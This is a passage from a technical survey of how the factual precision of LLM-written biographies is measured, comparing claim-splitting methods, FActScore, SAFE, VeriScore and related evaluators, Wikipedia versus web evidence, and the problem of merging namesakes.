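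Another approach is to keep the claim short and show the verifier the surrounding text. According to *The Warrant Gap* (2026), Wanner and colleagues proposed this in 2025 to avoid the conflict between isolating a claim and restoring its context. *The Warrant Gap* proposes a similar remedy, which is to split the claim but then score the evidence again against the whole claim.

Min and colleagues' annotators also judged claims in context. Their instructions gave the example of a sentence saying that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry while she was at the Sorbonne. The claim "Marie Curie was in Sorbonne University" counted as supported only if she was there when she won. Someone who saw only the claim would accept it if she had ever been there. Missing context caused only about 2 of the 30 automatic verifier errors that Min and colleagues examined, but that verifier searched only the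 subject's own Wikipedia page. A bare "she" or a common name is much riskier when a verifier searches the open web.

### Comparing the rules with human readers

In the 2025 thesis *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation*, annotators preferred the claims extracted under VeriScore's rules to those from the older evaluators FActScore and SAFE in 93% of cases. The result is not independent, because the thesis also introduces VeriScore as one of its contributions, and the list of claims that annotators prefer is not necessarily complete.

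*Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests extraction more directly by comparing extracted claims with lists made by people. It uses 600 sentences from Wikipedia biographies of women, half in English and the rest in French, Chinese or Azerbaijani. Three people listed each sentence's claims in English. The researchers adapted five extraction methods, not including SAFE, to all run on GPT-5.1. Another model then judged how closely the extracted claims matched the human ones.

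The F1 scores below are for the English sentences and are out of 100. F1 combines the share of extracted claims that match a human claim with the share of human claims that the method found.

| Method | Counting partial matches | Counting only exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 75.2 | 72.4 |
| VeriScore | 68.8 | 46.9 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 59.6 | 43.7 |
| FActScore | 52.9 | 27.8 |
| DnDScore | 41.9 | 11.6 |

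The scoring gives less credit when several extracted claims match the same human claim, which penalizes methods that produce nested lists and may explain part of FActScore's low result. Claimify's lead calls for more caution because the annotators corrected and completed machine-drafted lists, which appear to have come from a version of Claimify. People who correct a draft tend to keep much of its wording, which would help Claimify most in the column for exact matches. The gap between VeriScore and FActScore is easier to trust, since neither seems to have had this advantage.

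### Different lists from the same text

Even under the same rules, a language model can split a sentence into different claims from one run to the next. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Many of the differences may be harmless, such as a change of wording, but some will change the number of claims and therefore the score. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that testing two models on the same prompts does not remove this noise. A difference of a point or two between models may therefore come from how the claims were split.

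Some items on the lists were not claims. A biography of the singer Mindy Smith included a list of her releases, and VeriScore extracted bare titles such as "One Moment More" as claims and marked them supported, though it is hard to say how a title could be false. In a biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, it also counted "was a community leader" and the ungrammatical "was an community leader" as two supported claims. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 extracted items, and both judged that 24 were not claims. The general rate may not be 8%, because they chose the sample to contain equal numbers of supported and unsupported items, and of relevant and irrelevant ones.

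Individual mistakes like these may not matter much if the splitter is otherwise good. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates long answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual check of 120 randomly chosen passages and the claims extracted from them. The researchers found problems in 11. Five claims had shifted slightly in meaning, three passages needed further splitting, two claims contained unresolved references and one was uninformative. When the researchers corrected the claims and reran the rest of the pipeline, the scores of the faulty cases changed by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120 passages.

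This is consistent with Wanner and colleagues' findings, because *VetScore* tested the effect of repairing occasional errors within one style of splitting, whereas Wanner and colleagues changed the style for every sentence. The choice of style probably deserves more attention than occasional errors, at least when the splitter is a recent model. Repeated claims are a partial exception, because one biography can contain many of them.

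Anyone comparing models should therefore use the same splitting model, instruction and worked examples for every biography, and remove duplicate claims before calculating the score. Splitting a sample of the biographies twice gives a rough idea of how much the splits vary. It is also worth publishing the lists of claims so that other researchers can test a new verifier on them.

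## Checking claims against a fixed copy of Wikipedia

To avoid paying people to score the claims, Min and colleagues wrote a program, called an estimator, that estimates the score human annotators would give. They used it on 6,500 biographies that would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. According to the software's documentation (Min, 2023), the program costs about $1 per 100 sentences, or 8 cents for an eight-sentence biography.

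The knowledge source is a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 April 2023, around the time the annotators finished their work. The program cuts each article into passages of up to 256 tokens. To check a claim, it searches only the subject's own article and picks the five passages that best match the claim. The verifier receives these passages, the claim, and the true-or-false question. The user must supply the article's exact title, which keeps out pages about namesakes but requires someone to have already identified the right person.

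If the verifier's probabilities are available, the program checks whether "True" or "False" is more likely to be the next word. ChatGPT's probabilities were not available, so the program searches its reply for the two words. In Min's code, a reply with neither word counts as support unless it contains "not", "cannot", "unknown" or "information", so a vague answer can raise the score.

Simple word matching found passages about as well as two neural search programs. Asking the model whether each claim was true or false worked clearly better than having it turn the claim into a question and compare the answers. For the claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect, the question was "What is Samuel Oboh's job?" and the answer was "Vice President". Both descriptions are correct, but they do not match, so the evaluator rejected a supported claim.

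### The four variants

Min and colleagues compared four ways of judging a claim. The simplest gives the verifier only the claim and the question, and the standard method adds the five passages.

The third method hides each token of the claim in turn and uses a masked language model, a model trained to fill in gaps, to calculate how likely the hidden token is. The model is "nonparametric", meaning it looks for the missing words in a body of text, here Wikipedia. The program averages the probabilities and accepts the claim if the average is above 0.3. If the claim is that Edda Vornholt died in 1978 but her article gives 1987, "1978" should get a low probability.

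The fourth method accepts a claim only if it passes both the true-or-false test and the masked-word test. The program runs the second test only on claims that passed the first. The two tests can fail for different reasons. For example, the language model labeled the claim that Oboh was Nigerian as true even when given the passages, probably because of his name. The masked-word test correctly rejected the claim, using a passage that described him as a Canadian architect.

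The verifier was either ChatGPT or Inst-LLaMA, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the difference in percentage points between each estimated score and the human score, which was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI.

| Verifier and method | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 7.5 | 8.3 | 21.5 |
| Masked-word test alone | 14.8 | 13.7 | 1.4 |
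| Inst-LLaMA, no passages | 7.1 | 7.8 | 34.7 |
| Inst-LLaMA, passages | 14.1 | 17.1 | 0.1 |
| Inst-LLaMA, passages and masked-word test | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| ChatGPT, no passages | 39.6 | 31.7 | 3.3 |
| ChatGPT, passages | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| ChatGPT, passages and masked-word test | 5.2 | 4.7 | 8.7 |

Min and colleagues use "error rate" to mean the difference between the verifier's score and the score from human labels, not the share of claims the verifier got wrong. Random labels give every system a score of about 50%, which is close to the human scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, so they have lower error rates on both systems than Inst-LLaMA with retrieved passages.

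### The figure of "less than 2%"

The error rate of less than 2% claimed in the paper's abstract holds only if one picks the best row of the table for each system, since no row achieves it for all three. Inst-LLaMA with both tests is best for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, with errors of 1.4 and 0.4 points, but its error for PerplexityAI is 9.9 points. Dropping the masked-word test gives a better estimate for PerplexityAI. A researcher with a new model cannot choose a row this way, because the choice requires the human score that the estimator is supposed to replace.

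Min and colleagues recommend two variants, ChatGPT with passages and Inst-LLaMA with both tests. Across the three systems, the error averages 4.2 points for the ChatGPT variant and 3.9 for the Inst-LLaMA variant. These averages are a more realistic guide to the error a user can expect.

The second test can only turn acceptances into rejections. Inst-LLaMA with passages had overestimated the precision of InstructGPT and ChatGPT, so the extra rejections brought their scores close to the human ones. Its estimate for PerplexityAI was already almost exactly right at 71.6%, and the second test lowered it to 61.6%. The three systems still ranked in the correct order, but PerplexityAI's lead over ChatGPT shrank from 13 points to 3, so somebody relying on this variant would have concluded that search hardly helps.

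*Multi-FAct* (2024) repeated the comparison in eight languages, with the open model Mistral 7B as the verifier. With passages alone, the estimates were off by about 17 points on average. Adding the masked-word test reduced the average to 0.4 points, but positive errors in some languages offset negative ones in others. The average absolute error was about 1.7 points. That is still a good result, though the human score in this test was about 59%, close to the level at which the combined method had previously been most accurate.

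### Why errors cancel

An evaluator can judge individual claims badly and still produce an accurate average. To measure the accuracy of individual verdicts, Min and colleagues calculated an F1 score for finding unsupported claims. It combines the share of rejected claims that are unsupported with the share of unsupported claims that the evaluator rejects.

On ChatGPT's biographies, the ChatGPT verifier with passages had an F1 of 80.2, compared with 70.5 for Inst-LLaMA with both tests. Yet its estimate of the overall score was off by 6.8 points, while Inst-LLaMA's was off by 0.4. Most of the ChatGPT verifier's mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. Inst-LLaMA made more mistakes, but it wrongly rejected claims as well as wrongly accepting them, so the effects on its estimate largely cancelled out.

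Suppose that two evaluators check 100 claims, of which 60 are supported.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims accepted | 8 | 12 |
| Supported claims rejected | 0 | 12 |
| Wrong verdicts | 8 | 24 |
| F1 | 89 | 70 |
| Estimated precision | 68% | 60% |
| Error in the estimate | 8 points | 0 |

Evaluator B misjudges claims three times as often as evaluator A, but its estimate of factual precision is exactly right. A is still the better choice for an editor who wants to know which claims to remove.

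B's accuracy also depends on how many of the biographies' claims are supported. It accepts 30% of unsupported claims and rejects 20% of supported ones, so its errors cancel out only when 60% of the claims are supported. If 90 of 100 claims were supported, B would reject 18 supported claims and accept 3 unsupported ones, giving an estimate of 75% instead of 90%. This may partly explain why the combined method underestimated PerplexityAI, the most accurate of the three systems. An evaluator that gave accurate estimates for the models of 2023 could therefore be badly wrong about today's more accurate ones.

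The most striking mismatch was also on PerplexityAI's biographies, where Inst-LLaMA with passages came within 0.1 points of the human score but had an F1 of only 51.1. It must have rejected about as many claims as the annotators did, so roughly half of its rejections were wrong, and it missed roughly half of the unsupported claims.

### When five passages are not enough

Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from the variant with the best F1, in which ChatGPT judged each claim using five passages. In 70% of them, none of the passages contained direct evidence for or against the claim. In another 17%, the right passage was among the five but the others distracted the model, which answered correctly when given the right passage alone. The model simply misread the right passage in only one case. A better verifier would therefore have corrected few of these mistakes without better evidence.

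Evidence against a claim is hard to find when the claim is false because something never happened. PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the notable films of the actress Julia Faye. Her Wikipedia article does not mention the film, and the film's article does not mention her, but neither states that she was not in it. A reader of both articles can reasonably conclude that the claim is unsupported. The verifier receives only five passages from her article, totaling at most 1,280 tokens. If the article is longer, those passages cannot show whether the rest of it mentions the film.

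Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that annotators had labelled Not-supported. Checking seven of them required reading a whole page. One was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to various charities, which his article does not mention. Another ten contradicted a single sentence on a word, number or name, such as the year the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen.

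One remedy is to show the verifier the whole article, which is more practical now that models can read long texts. *It's All Training* does this with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. This should help with Faye's films, but not when the evidence is on another page. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a claim, in a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The director's name is in the film's article but not in Flaherty's, so FActScore rejects the claim even though it is correct.

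The human annotators could search all of Wikipedia, but they sometimes missed evidence outside the subject's own article. For example, they rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which appears in the Wikipedia article about the newspaper but not in the one about him. Three of the 30 Not-supported labels were annotation errors, typically for this reason. Annotation errors may therefore explain part of the difference between the estimator and the annotators.

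When Amatya and colleagues rechecked claims against the subject's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia instead of the web, measured precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers.

### Same ranking, different scores

The two recommended variants' scores for twelve models have a correlation of 0.99, where 1 would mean that they lie exactly on a straight line. But correlation does not measure whether the scores agree. GPT-4 scored 73.1% with the ChatGPT verifier and 59.9% with Inst-LLaMA and both tests. It scored slightly higher than ChatGPT with the first variant and slightly lower with the second. Min and colleagues advise users to run both variants and report their correlation, but publishing both sets of scores would be more informative.

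The software's default settings can also change the score. If a biography has fewer than ten claims, the program multiplies its precision by exp(1 − 10/*n*), where *n* is the number of claims. A biography with five claims and 100% precision therefore scores 37%. The paper's formula does not include this penalty, and the program also returns the score without it. The program does not detect refusals by default, so it may treat a refusal as a biography and split it into claims.

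*OpenFActScore* replaces the commercial models in the pipeline with open ones. Open models are usually cheaper, and researchers can keep the same version for later comparisons. The original pipeline needed InstructGPT to split the text even when Inst-LLaMA checked the claims, and the first LLaMA weights are no longer easy to obtain.

The paper tests Llama 3.1, Gemma, Qwen and Olmo on both tasks. For splitting, it compares each model's claims with the human-corrected ones by similarity in meaning. The scores were 0.867 for Gemma, 0.864 for Olmo, 0.813 for Llama 3.1 and 0.619 for Qwen. For checking, it compares the models' estimates with the human scores.

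| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | – |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 27.8 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 55.6 |

Gemma's total error was 12.2 points, close to the two original variants' 12.7 and 11.7. Olmo was good at splitting text into claims but poor at verifying them, accepting far too many. The final version uses Olmo to split and Gemma to verify. Gemma was also marginally better at splitting, but Olmo's developers have published its training data, which suited the aim of a fully open pipeline.

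*OpenFActScore* then scored ten of the models from the original study. Six of them are enough to show the pattern.

| Model | ChatGPT, passages | Inst-LLaMA, both tests | OpenFActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
| Alpaca 13B | 47.7 | 40.3 | 30.0 |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 9.2 |

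The correlation with both original variants is again above 0.99, and the ranking is the same as with the ChatGPT verifier. But the scores are 8 to 25 points lower than that verifier's, and 4 to 14 points lower than those of Inst-LLaMA with both tests.

Gemma is probably not the main cause, because it gave ChatGPT 60.0% on the claims from the human study, slightly more than the annotators did. The 46.5% comes from biographies of a different set of people, but Inst-LLaMA with both tests gave ChatGPT similar scores on the two sets (58.7% and 60.4%). Olmo's way of splitting the text is therefore a likely explanation. The combined pipeline's scores can rank models, but it is unclear how close they are to the precision that people would find, because the paper does not compare the pipeline with human labels.

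## Checking claims against web search

A search engine covers newspapers, university pages, obituaries and library catalogues as well as Wikipedia, so an evaluator that uses one can check more claims about more people. However, nobody has selected the evidence it returns, and that evidence may change from one day to the next.

### One claim in SAFE

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator by Wei and colleagues, can search several times for each claim that passes its relevance check.

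Suppose one of these claims is "Edda Vornholt died in 1978", when she actually died in 1987. The language model writes a query, perhaps "Edda Vornholt botanist death", and the program sends it to Google. The results might be a catalogue entry for her book and a history of the botanical garden in Kiel, neither of which gives her date of death. The program shows the model these results and prompts it for another query. This time the model writes "Edda Vornholt obituary", and the search returns a botanical society's notice that gives the year as 1987. After up to five searches, the model reads the claim together with the results and decides whether they support it. Here the answer should be no, and it would also be no if none of the searches had turned up a date.

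Repeated searching is thorough but slow. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count up to 13 calls to a model or search engine for each relevant claim: two to rewrite it and check its relevance, five to write queries, five to run them and one to reach a verdict. ChatGPT's biographies in the 2023 FActScore study averaged 34.7 claims, so one biography could take about 450 calls.

### VeriScore's single search

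*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses a simpler method with only one search per claim. The claim is the query, and the verifier receives up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a snippet (the short extract that a search engine displays), but does not open the pages.

Using the claim itself as the search query has a drawback when the claim is wrong. A search for "Edda Vornholt died in 1978" may favour pages that contain the number 1978, whereas a neutral query about her death would not. Unlike VeriScore, SAFE can also try a different query after a poor first search.

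Song and colleagues define the verdicts in terms of the parts of a claim. The claim that Vornholt received her doctorate from Kiel in 1929 has three parts: the degree, the university and the year.

- **Supported:** at least one result supports each part, and no result contradicts any part.
- **Contradicted:** a result contradicts at least one part, and no result supports that part.
- **Inconclusive:** for at least one part, the results offer neither support nor contradiction, or they offer both.

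Three annotators applied these rules to 320 claims from eight kinds of text, including biographies. They judged 55% of the claims supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42.2% inconclusive. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one "unsupported" label for their automatic verifier.

Song and colleagues checked by hand 15 claims that search snippets had left inconclusive. Two were too vague to verify, and a full page confirmed only one. Further searching on the other 12 produced only a weak contradiction of one claim. The sample is tiny, and the examples in the paper concern software, batteries and archaeology. Full pages may help more with biographies, since an obituary can easily mention a date that its snippet omits.

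Biographies otherwise suit the method fairly well. The supported claims that Song and colleagues examined resembled encyclopedic writing, and *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation* describes VeriScore as most effective on Wikipedia-style claims. Claims about a person's qualities are harder to check. One example attributes the flawless execution of a field manoeuvre in the Philippines to the leadership and strategic acumen of a man named Marshall. A search snippet might confirm that the manoeuvre took place, but judging Marshall's part in its success would require much more reading.

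Even with one search per claim, VeriScore was expensive to run on commercial models. Evaluating 400 answers by GPT-4o cost $1,038, or about $2.60 each, so Song and colleagues trained smaller open models to do the same work. In 2026, *Only Say What You Know*, which trains models to leave out doubtful claims, still used VeriScore as its main measure, running it with GPT-5.

### Was SAFE better than people?

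Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with the human labels from the FActScore study. According to The Decoder, SAFE gave the same verdict as the annotators on 72% of 16,011 claims. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76 and the annotators right in 19. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the annotators.

If those 100 cases are typical, and if SAFE and the annotators were correct whenever they agreed, SAFE judged about 93% of the claims correctly and the annotators about 77%. Both figures are probably too high, because SAFE and the annotators can make the same mistake. SAFE's 76% in the sample has a margin of error of about eight points either way, which is too small to explain its lead.

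The cost advantage depends on the model. SAFE ran on GPT-3.5, which was cheap. Song and colleagues estimated that with GPT-4, the fixed instructions for rewriting claims and checking their relevance would alone cost about $1.70 per 100 claims. That is roughly 60 cents for an average ChatGPT biography, excluding the cost of searches.

Wei and colleagues concluded that language models could be "superhuman" raters. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the field's claims, objected that the word apparently meant "better than an underpaid crowd worker", not better than a real fact-checker, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. He called the description misleading and compared it to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. The longer version of his post in ForkLog includes the caveat that he had read the paper quickly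 and could not work out much about the human raters.

Marcus was a little hard on the annotators, who had fact-checking experience and had passed a qualification test. But most claims had only one annotator. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), which questions the human baselines in language benchmarks, describes a test whose human score came from a majority vote among five workers. A similar vote on the biographies would have removed some careless errors and probably narrowed SAFE's lead.

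A more serious problem is that the annotators could use only Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web. If a newspaper confirmed a claim that Wikipedia omitted, an annotator was right to answer "Not-supported" and SAFE was right to answer "supported". Marking the annotator wrong in that case would penalise them for following the instructions. SAFE's lead therefore reflects its better evidence as well as any advantage in judgement. A fair comparison would either let the annotators use Google or limit SAFE to Wikipedia.

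It would also include experts, as VentureBeat argued. *Advancing AI Factuality* found that specialists in seven fields reliably caught factual errors in long answers that crowd workers often missed. It also found that OpenAI's Deep Research, a newer agent that searches the web at length, correctly classified only 63.89% of claims from history and politics books when it had three labels to choose from. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact's professional fact-checkers had rated. Political claims and claims that draw on a whole book are much harder to check than a birthplace, so neither test shows that an expert would beat SAFE at checking biographies. SAFE's better results than annotators who could use only Wikipedia don't show that it would beat an expert, either.

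### Searching less

Most later evaluators try to use fewer searches. FIRE (Xie et al., 2025) still handles each claim separately but stops searching once the model can decide. FaStFact (2025) first lets the model settle the claims it is confident about. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact then checks the remaining claims against longer passages from documents, because snippets are often insufficient.

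*VeriFastScore* (2025) introduces a faster version of VeriScore. It first searches once per sentence, then gives all the results to a small model that extracts and judges the claims in a single pass. The model was trained on labels from VeriScore, so the strong correlation between the two evaluators' scores mainly shows that it learned to imitate VeriScore, presumably including some of its mistakes.

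FactReasoner, which *FactCorrector* uses to find errors before correcting them, combines the search results differently. Each claim starts with a 50% probability of being true. Each result also has a starting probability, which might be 99% for a reliable source and less for a doubtful one. A model then estimates which results support or contradict each claim, and which support or contradict each other. FactReasoner uses these estimates and the starting probabilities to calculate a new probability for every claim. It labels a claim true if the probability is above 50%, false if it is below 50%, and unverified if it is exactly 50%. This lets a reliable page outweigh a poor one, whereas under VeriScore's rules a single contradicting page is enough to make a claim unsupported. However, somebody has to decide in advance how reliable each source is.

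Zheng and colleagues trained a small model, EAVer, to manage the whole checking process. It groups claims about the same person or thing and rates its confidence in each claim. If it is highly confident about every claim in a group, it judges them without searching. Otherwise it searches for the group as a whole, writes a short note on what it found, and can reuse the note for later claims. This should especially help with biographies, because nearly all their claims concern one person and separate searches often return the same pages.

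The comparison below uses FaStFact-Bench, a collection of long answers with 6,954 human-labelled claims. Macro-F1 is the average of an evaluator's F1 scores on supported and unsupported claims. The number of searches is an average over this collection and a second one.

| Evaluator | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48.1% |
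| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1% |

SAFE made the most searches but accepted the largest share of unsupported claims, so more searching did not bring better verdicts here. The rows are not strictly comparable, because Zheng and colleagues score only claims that match one on the benchmark's list. FIRE's claims matched that list far less often than EAVer's, so the two scores are based on different sets of claims. Every evaluator accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims it was scored on, which would make a biography's precision look too high.

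Claude Opus 4.8 did so well without any search because a large recent model has already learned a great deal about the subjects that benchmarks cover. It was much less reliable on the second collection, where it accepted 68.8% of unsupported claims. Memory is also least useful for obscure people, whose biographies most need checking.

EAVer's shortcut carries a similar risk. On the second collection, 85.1% of its verdicts were correct when its confidence was high, 67.3% when it was medium and 80.4% when it was low. About one in seven high-confidence verdicts was wrong, and a search might have corrected some of them. If the evaluator and the model that wrote the biography learned the same mistake from similar training text, the evaluator will confirm it. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence verdicts are less accurate than low-confidence ones because familiar subjects lead to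 broad queries. For example, Albert Einstein received the 1921 Nobel Prize in 1922, so pages about it mention both years and the model can easily misread them.

### The same claims with two sources

Amatya and colleagues measured how much the choice of source matters by using the same verifier to check the same biography claims against web search results and Wikipedia. They used 489 FActScore prompts that all the models had answered and whose subjects had Wikipedia articles. For the web check, VeriScore supplied up to ten search results per claim. For the Wikipedia check, a word-matching program split a 2023 copy of the subject's article into 25-word passages and retrieved those closest to the claim.

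For the untrained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, precision was 35.1% when claims were checked against the web and 14.0% when they were checked against Wikipedia. The two checks gave the same verdict on 72.9% of its claims. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported, and few others.

The averages make it possible to reconstruct a typical biography by this model, with about 28 claims:

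| | Supported by the article | Not supported by the article |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the web** | 5 | 7 |
| **Not supported by the web** | 0 or 1 | 15 |

Almost all the disagreement comes from the seven claims that only the web supported. At most one or two of these can be irrelevant to the subject, because removing irrelevant claims lowered the number of web-supported claims per biography only from 12.0 to 10.6. Most of the others were presumably either missing from the article or in a passage the program failed to find.

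Both explanations have some support. Two human annotators audited a sample of the claims. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the web check's acceptances but only 78% of the Wikipedia check's rejections. The search results therefore did state most of the extra claims that the web check accepted, while the Wikipedia check missed some evidence that was in the article. The gap also depends on using only the subject's own article, since other Wikipedia pages would have supported more claims.

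Changing the source also changed the ranking of the methods that Amatya and colleagues compared. The table gives the results for the untrained model and the five training methods.

| Model | Claims per biography | Precision with the web | Same verdict from both sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 72.9% |
| FLAME | 23.6 | 33.8% | 72.9% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.4% | 73.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 76.0% |
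| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 75.2% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.5% | 84.1% |

When claims were checked against web search, FLAME and FactGRPO had slightly lower precision than the untrained model. With Wikipedia as the source, both had higher precision, and FactGRPO's improvement was statistically significant. Whether FactGRPO appears to improve biographies therefore depends on the source. KnowRL had significantly lower precision than the untrained model with either source. FAITH had the highest precision with both, but it made hardly any claims.

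The reversal reflects small differences on the web, where FLAME, FactGRPO and the untrained model scored within 1.3 points of each other. A larger difference is more likely to persist when the source changes, as KnowRL's did.

In another test by Amatya and colleagues, web search and Wikipedia gave more consistent results. The test compared the published version of FactAlign with the model it was built on, using general factual questions and a score that combines precision and recall. FactAlign scored 2.7 points higher when claims were checked against web search and 3.1 points higher when they were checked against an index of 33 million Wikipedia passages from December 2021. The two sources may have agreed better because this index covered many articles, not only one about the subject.

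Differences between scores may also be partly run-to-run noise. When Amatya and colleagues evaluated one model twice on 64 of these questions, its score changed by 1.5 points. They therefore evaluated FactAlign and its base model together, on the same questions and with the same search setup.

### Choosing a source

The main argument for using the web is that it covers people without a Wikipedia article and details that Wikipedia's editors left out. The web is also more current. A copy of Wikipedia from 2023 cannot confirm that a politician took office in 2025, so a biography that correctly says so would score lower.

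Checking claims against a fixed collection makes a score easier to reproduce, because search results change as pages appear and disappear and as the search engine revises its ranking. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained EAVer on a fixed local collection, but they tested it with Google.

Their results also suggest that a web-based evaluator can judge the same claims differently when it is run again. The second collection in their comparison came from VeriFastScore, which used VeriScore to produce its labels. When they ran VeriScore on this collection again, its macro-F1 was only 63.4, and it accepted 55% of the claims it had apparently marked unsupported before. They ran it with GPT-4.1, and the search results had probably changed too, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the web.

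Wikipedia also has better quality control than the open web, at least for well-known people. Its editors can challenge or remove unsourced statements. A web search may return a university's staff page next to an amateur family tree, and VeriScore's rules treat both alike. Ten search results may also not be independent sources, because many websites copy from Wikipedia or from each other.

The web may also contain the model's own errors. If somebody publishes a generated biography in which Vornholt falsified specimens, a later search can find that page, which can then be counted as support. A copy of Wikipedia from before the model's release cannot contain that model's inventions, but it may contain an old mistake that the model learned in training, and that mistake will pass the check.

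The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen shows how this could happen even when publishers are careful. News reports about his complaint repeat ChatGPT's false story that he murdered his children in order to explain the complaint. A search for that claim would therefore probably return several pages containing those words. A person reading the articles would understand at once that the story is false, but a verifier given only titles and snippets might miss this, particularly if a snippet ends before the denial.

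When the subject has a Wikipedia article, it makes sense to check the claims against both Wikipedia and the web and publish both scores. A person can then start by reviewing the claims that only the web supports, which would number about seven in a biography like those by the untrained Llama model. When the subject has no article, researchers should save the search results with their dates and links, and preferably the pages too. Others can then judge the claims again on the same evidence, even if they can no longer repeat the search.

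## Making sure the evidence concerns the right person

A search for a person's name may return pages about other people with the same name. As a result, the model that writes the biography may merge facts about several people into one life, which is known as entity conflation, and the evaluator may accept a false claim about the subject because it is true of a namesake. Either mistake can make the score too high.

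*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives an example of a biography that merges two people. The open model Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but the birth year is that of a swimmer and the death year is that of a man of the same name known for American football. The text has a FActScore of 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim in it, even though no swimmer called Dick Hanley died in 1970.

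The 100% follows from FActScore's definition, under which any Wikipedia article can support a claim. The program by Min and colleagues searches only one article, so it would detect the mix-up if it were given the right title. A verifier that receives only the claim "Dick Hanley died on 16 December 1970" can't detect it, because it must give the same verdict whether the claim comes from a biography of the swimmer or of the other man.

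### Two people named Edda Vornholt

Suppose that the encyclopedia also has an article on a second Edda Vornholt, an Austrian chess player, and that a model writes this:

> Edda Vornholt was a botanist from Lübeck who took her doctorate in 1929 and catalogued the mosses of Iceland. She also played chess for Austria, won the national title in 1958, taught the game in Graz and died in 2003.

| Claim | Botanist's article | Chess player's article |
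|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | Supports it | No support |
| She came from Lübeck | Supports it | No support |
| She took her doctorate in 1929 | Supports it | No support |
| She catalogued the mosses of Iceland | Supports it | No support |
| She played chess for Austria | No support | Supports it |
| She won the national title in 1958 | No support | Supports it |
| She taught chess in Graz | No support | Supports it |
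| She died in 2003 | No support | Supports it |
| **Supported claims** | **4 of 8** | **4 of 8** |

The biography scores 100% when each of its eight claims is checked separately against the whole encyclopedia, but only 50% when they are checked against either woman's article alone. A reader would have little reason to suspect a problem, because a botanist could also play chess.

If the second sentence had begun "Another Edda Vornholt played chess for Austria", the text's 100% score would have been correct. Scoring the text correctly therefore requires knowing whether it presents one person or several, and a list of separate claims does not contain that information.

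### How D-FActScore works

Chiang and Lee changed FActScore to deal with this. Their version, D-FActScore (the D stands for "Disambig"), has four steps:

1. **Split the text.** GPT-3.5 splits the biography into claims, as in FActScore.
2. **Group the claims.** Two claims belong together if a reader with no other knowledge might think they concern the same individual. GPT-3.5 does the grouping from the full text and the list of claims, with four worked examples to follow.
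3. **Link each group to one person.** The evaluator looks for the person whose Wikipedia article supports the largest share of the group's claims. Trying everybody in Wikipedia would take too long, so it considers only the people in the five passages that the writing model received.
4. **Verify the claims.** The verifier checks each claim against the article of the person linked to its group and ignores all other articles.

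The score is then

D-FActScore = number of claims that their own group's article supports ÷ number of all claims.

The merged text about Vornholt forms one group and scores 50%. The version with "Another Edda Vornholt" forms two groups, each with its own article, and scores 100%.

Both patterns occur in real output. One biography in the study described John Hemming as a historian and explorer of the Amazon, but then said he had attended the school of a second John Hemming and earned the Oxford physics degree of a third. It had a FActScore of 100% and a D-FActScore of 71%. Another text described two men called Joseph F. Smith, one a church president born in 1838 and the other a Pennsylvania politician born in 1920, but made clear that they were different people. It scored 87% on both measures.

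### How often models merged people

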